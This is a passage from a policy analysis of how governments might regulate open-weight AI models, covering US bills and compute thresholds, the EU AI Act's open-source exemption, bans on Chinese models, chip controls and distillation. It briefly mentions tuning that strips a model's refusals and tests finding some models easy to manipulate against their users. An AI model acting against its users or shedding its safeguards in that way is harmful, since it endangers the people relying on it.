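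The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest closed models have probably exceeded that threshold, but many of the open models that followed them have not. Inkling's pretraining used about a ninth of the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would need 160 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach it, over three times as many as Inkling, though reinforcement learning could supply some of the compute.

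The threshold also becomes less useful as training takes less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, so matching one that took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Yet *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. The law could therefore cover a dangerous ability when a leading lab first develops it but not when a follower publishes a model that has it.

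Counting tuning towards the threshold creates a different problem. A small company that lightly tunes a published model above 10^26 FLOP and offers the result to others might become a "frontier developer" too. The heavier duties, such as an annual audit, would not apply to it, because they start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on fresh findings. Such an order could stop a planned release. After publication, it could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not disable the ones people already have.

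The other bills go further in some respects. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a kill-switch bill in July. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, expressly defines deployment to include open-source release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that bill's penalties and scope.

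| Bill | Main requirement | What it could mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before deployment; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | The power to block works only before publication |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models need approval before release | Approval would in practice be permanent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most powerful systems must be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down | A developer can't shut down private copies, so a strict reading would rule out publishing |
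| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP must join a federal testing programme before deploying a model | Publishing without taking part would be illegal |

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could discourage developers from publishing models more than any test would, because they cannot supervise people who run the models privately. The effect would depend heavily on whether developers remained liable after someone else modified their models.

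The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open models keep trailing closed ones by about four months, they will by then have overtaken closed models that have not yet been built.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". California, New York and Illinois have already enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much of this state legislation, as would a Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Sponsors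 will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

A US law restricting open releases would matter most for the leading closed labs. If one of them wanted to publish its best model, the law could prevent that model's abilities from becoming widely available until an open developer caught up. Blocking the release of a weaker model would achieve much less. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, for example, the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been public for almost a month.

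Özcan and colleagues propose tying a model's degree of openness to evidence. Developers would open a model in tiers, and only when they could credibly show that the risks were under control. This would avoid treating every open release alike, but it would still need a regulator that can judge the evidence, and it would bind only the companies that the regulator has authority over.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

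The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The law covers any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models.

A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, the design and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licence, requires very large companies to get separate permission. A developer that charges for the model also loses the exemption.

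The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Inkling took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, going by the rule for training compute. That is just over the threshold, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption even though its weights are public.

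The EU's threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it covers more open models. As training capable models takes less compute, more of them will fall below this threshold too, but the Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it if the model's abilities or reach justify doing so.

Someone who tunes a model can also legally become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the tuning uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original developer hasn't disclosed that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new provider is generally responsible only for the changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider takes on the heavier duties as well.

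Most tuning falls far below this threshold. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, continued pretraining took 0.5% of the original compute. Cursor would have easily exceeded the threshold with Composer 2.5. If 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training, that training used more than five times as much as the base model had needed. A compute rule therefore exempts ordinary businesses and covers companies that do most of the training themselves. It doesn't cover changes that take little compute but matter for safety, such as removing a model's refusals.

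The Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies that sell services in Europe have good reason to comply, but foreign labs with no European business have much less. A withdrawal order, like an American emergency order, also does little about copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

### Banning or avoiding Chinese models

A ban on use is meant to cover models that rules on release can't. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models, which set off the dispute over Nvidia's open letter. The White House was still considering a ban in late August, while a draft order to create a public-private body to supervise releases had reportedly stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access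 to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The appeal suggests that companies still feared restrictions.

Much of the disagreement is about enforcement. MacCarthy cites the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, since criminals abroad could still download the weights. MacCarthy also opposes a general ban on open models, but thinks the government should ban models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that this narrower ban could be enforced because people would need a site like Hugging Face to get such a model or a cloud company to run it, and American law can reach both.

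He is partly right. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1.4 terabytes of memory even when quantized, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. But people can share files without Hugging Face. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, and even Kimi's quantized weights would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Foreign hosting companies could run the model for people who lack the machines. A ban would therefore deter casual users and inconvenience some criminals, but have little effect on a foreign government or a well-organised gang.

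Restricting American companies to domestic open models would mostly hurt legitimate users. By Raschka's measure, a company under that restriction would have been about six months behind the frontier in early December instead of three. Banning only models that had failed a test would do much less harm, provided that companies could switch to a safer model of similar ability.

Government purchasing rules have a narrower aim, which makes them easier to defend. An agency that refuses to use a Chinese model protects its own data and software from hidden flaws, even if everyone else keeps using the model. But the rule has to define which derived models it covers, and the origins of a model can be hard to establish:

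| Model | Where its weights began | Other sources of its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer 2 | China, with Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's own training in the United States |
| DeepSeek's tuned versions of Llama | The United States | Reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | The United States | Outputs from Chinese open models |

A rule that covers only weights would exclude Composer 2 but allow Nemotron. A rule that also covers training data would exclude all three and much of the American open-model industry.

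An inspector who has the weights of both the original model and a suspected copy can often recognise light tuning, because most of the numbers have barely changed. Heavy further training makes this harder. Distillation leaves no shared weights, and when a supplier offers its model only as a service, its customers can't make the comparison. Suppliers don't always name their base model, as when Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi. An agency would therefore need suppliers to disclose their base models and sources of training data. It would also need penalties for false statements and access to training records when it doubts a disclosure.

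### Chips, weights and distillation

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. These controls affect future models but not the copying of published weights, which requires no advanced chips. Running a very large model does require them.

If the controls left a Chinese developer with a quarter of the training compute it would otherwise have, it could still match a given model once the compute needed had halved twice. That would take about nine months with a halving time of 4.6 months, based on Epoch AI's index, or about 17 months with the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues estimated from older models. So even effective controls would only delay a given ability, and they would have to do so again for each new generation of closed models. The developer could shorten the wait by using more of its chips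 for training, renting some abroad or distilling a stronger model.

Smuggling can weaken the controls further. At hearings in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known, according to Hashim and colleagues.

In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption put the marginal-risk argument into law, since the restriction on a closed model would end once a more powerful open model was published. The rule also addressed theft and leaks without restricting open publication. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

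Controls on distillation restrict another input to training, the text that leading models generate. MacCarthy reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Punishing a company after it has published a model might discourage further distillation, but would not remove what the model had learned. Limits on fake accounts and resold access would take effect earlier. But they work only if every provider of a strong closed model enforces them, and a company can also distill an open model that has already learned from a closed one.

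### Promoting American open models

A government can also try to give users a better alternative. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and proposed giving startups and researchers better access to computing power. In September 2026 a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). But the White House's 24-page technology strategy, published in August, does not mention open weights. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House does not present the strategy as complete, and that its science office still has to produce a plan for AI.

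Leading labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes limiting this protection to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

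The schedule addresses a weakness of American labs, which publish open models so irregularly that a company building on one can't tell when a successor will arrive. The Manhattan Institute adds that independent tests have found Chinese models much easier to manipulate into acting against their users' wishes than American ones. Many hosting firms can offer the same open model, so they compete to run it at close to the cost of computing.

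This plan could work even if Chinese labs kept publishing, because it aims to attract users rather than deny them access. The safe harbour could also help labs counter distillation by letting them share warnings, so a distiller couldn't move unnoticed from one provider to the next.

The timing would be difficult, however. If a lab published a model six months after first selling it, other open models would probably have overtaken it, since open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. The release would then add little risk but attract few users who wanted the strongest open model. A release after two months would attract more of these users but give defenders less time. Publishing would also make the model easier to distil, because everyone could see its full probabilities. A lab that considered this a greater threat than distillation of its closed models could decline the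 safe harbour.

### Strengthening defences

Measures that make attacks more difficult are useful regardless of who published the model an attacker uses. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and others released in June, would require AI companies to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix security flaws. Many of these maintainers look after code that large companies depend on. They are also struggling with large numbers of AI-generated bug reports, so a tool that only found more flaws would add to their work.

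AISI estimated in July that open models trail the leading models by four to seven months in hacking. If that is right, early access to a leading model gives maintainers roughly that long to prepare. Some of that time is lost if maintainers get the model only when everyone else does, or if users install the fixes slowly. Slow updates are especially dangerous now that GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Public money for updating software in hospitals and factories may therefore prevent more harm than money spent only on finding flaws.

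The same draft would set up government laboratories to test AI systems and make it easier for companies to share information about attacks. It would also have Congress's auditors examine how well AI companies protect their models' weights. This review is relevant to open models because thieves can publish the weights of a closed model.

### China's policy

China's government has generally encouraged open release. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, from July 2025, called for international open-source communities and easier access to AI. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public in mainland China to meet content and safety standards, but they don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there. A Chinese lab therefore faces more regulation under those rules for opening a chatbot at home than for only publishing weights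 abroad.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns that open release can spread a base model's flaws to products built on it and can help criminals train harmful versions. The framework is guidance and sets no binding limit on publication. The clearest restraint so far has been Z.ai's decision to delay publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

A Chinese decision to stop open releases would affect the lag far more than an American ban on using the models. Everyone could keep the existing weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model until a developer elsewhere overtook it. If American developers kept trailing by as much as Amazon did with Ergo, open models would end up about six months behind. Companies outside China that build on Chinese base models would have to find new ones.

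China could also limit only the models most capable at hacking or biology. MacCarthy suggests that the two governments cooperate on narrow dangers they both fear, and points to AI safety talks that were due to begin in September. If they agreed to run shared tests before models are published, the tests would cover many of the developers that national rules miss. But each government would have to trust the other's testing, and developers in other countries could still publish the kind of model that both had held back.
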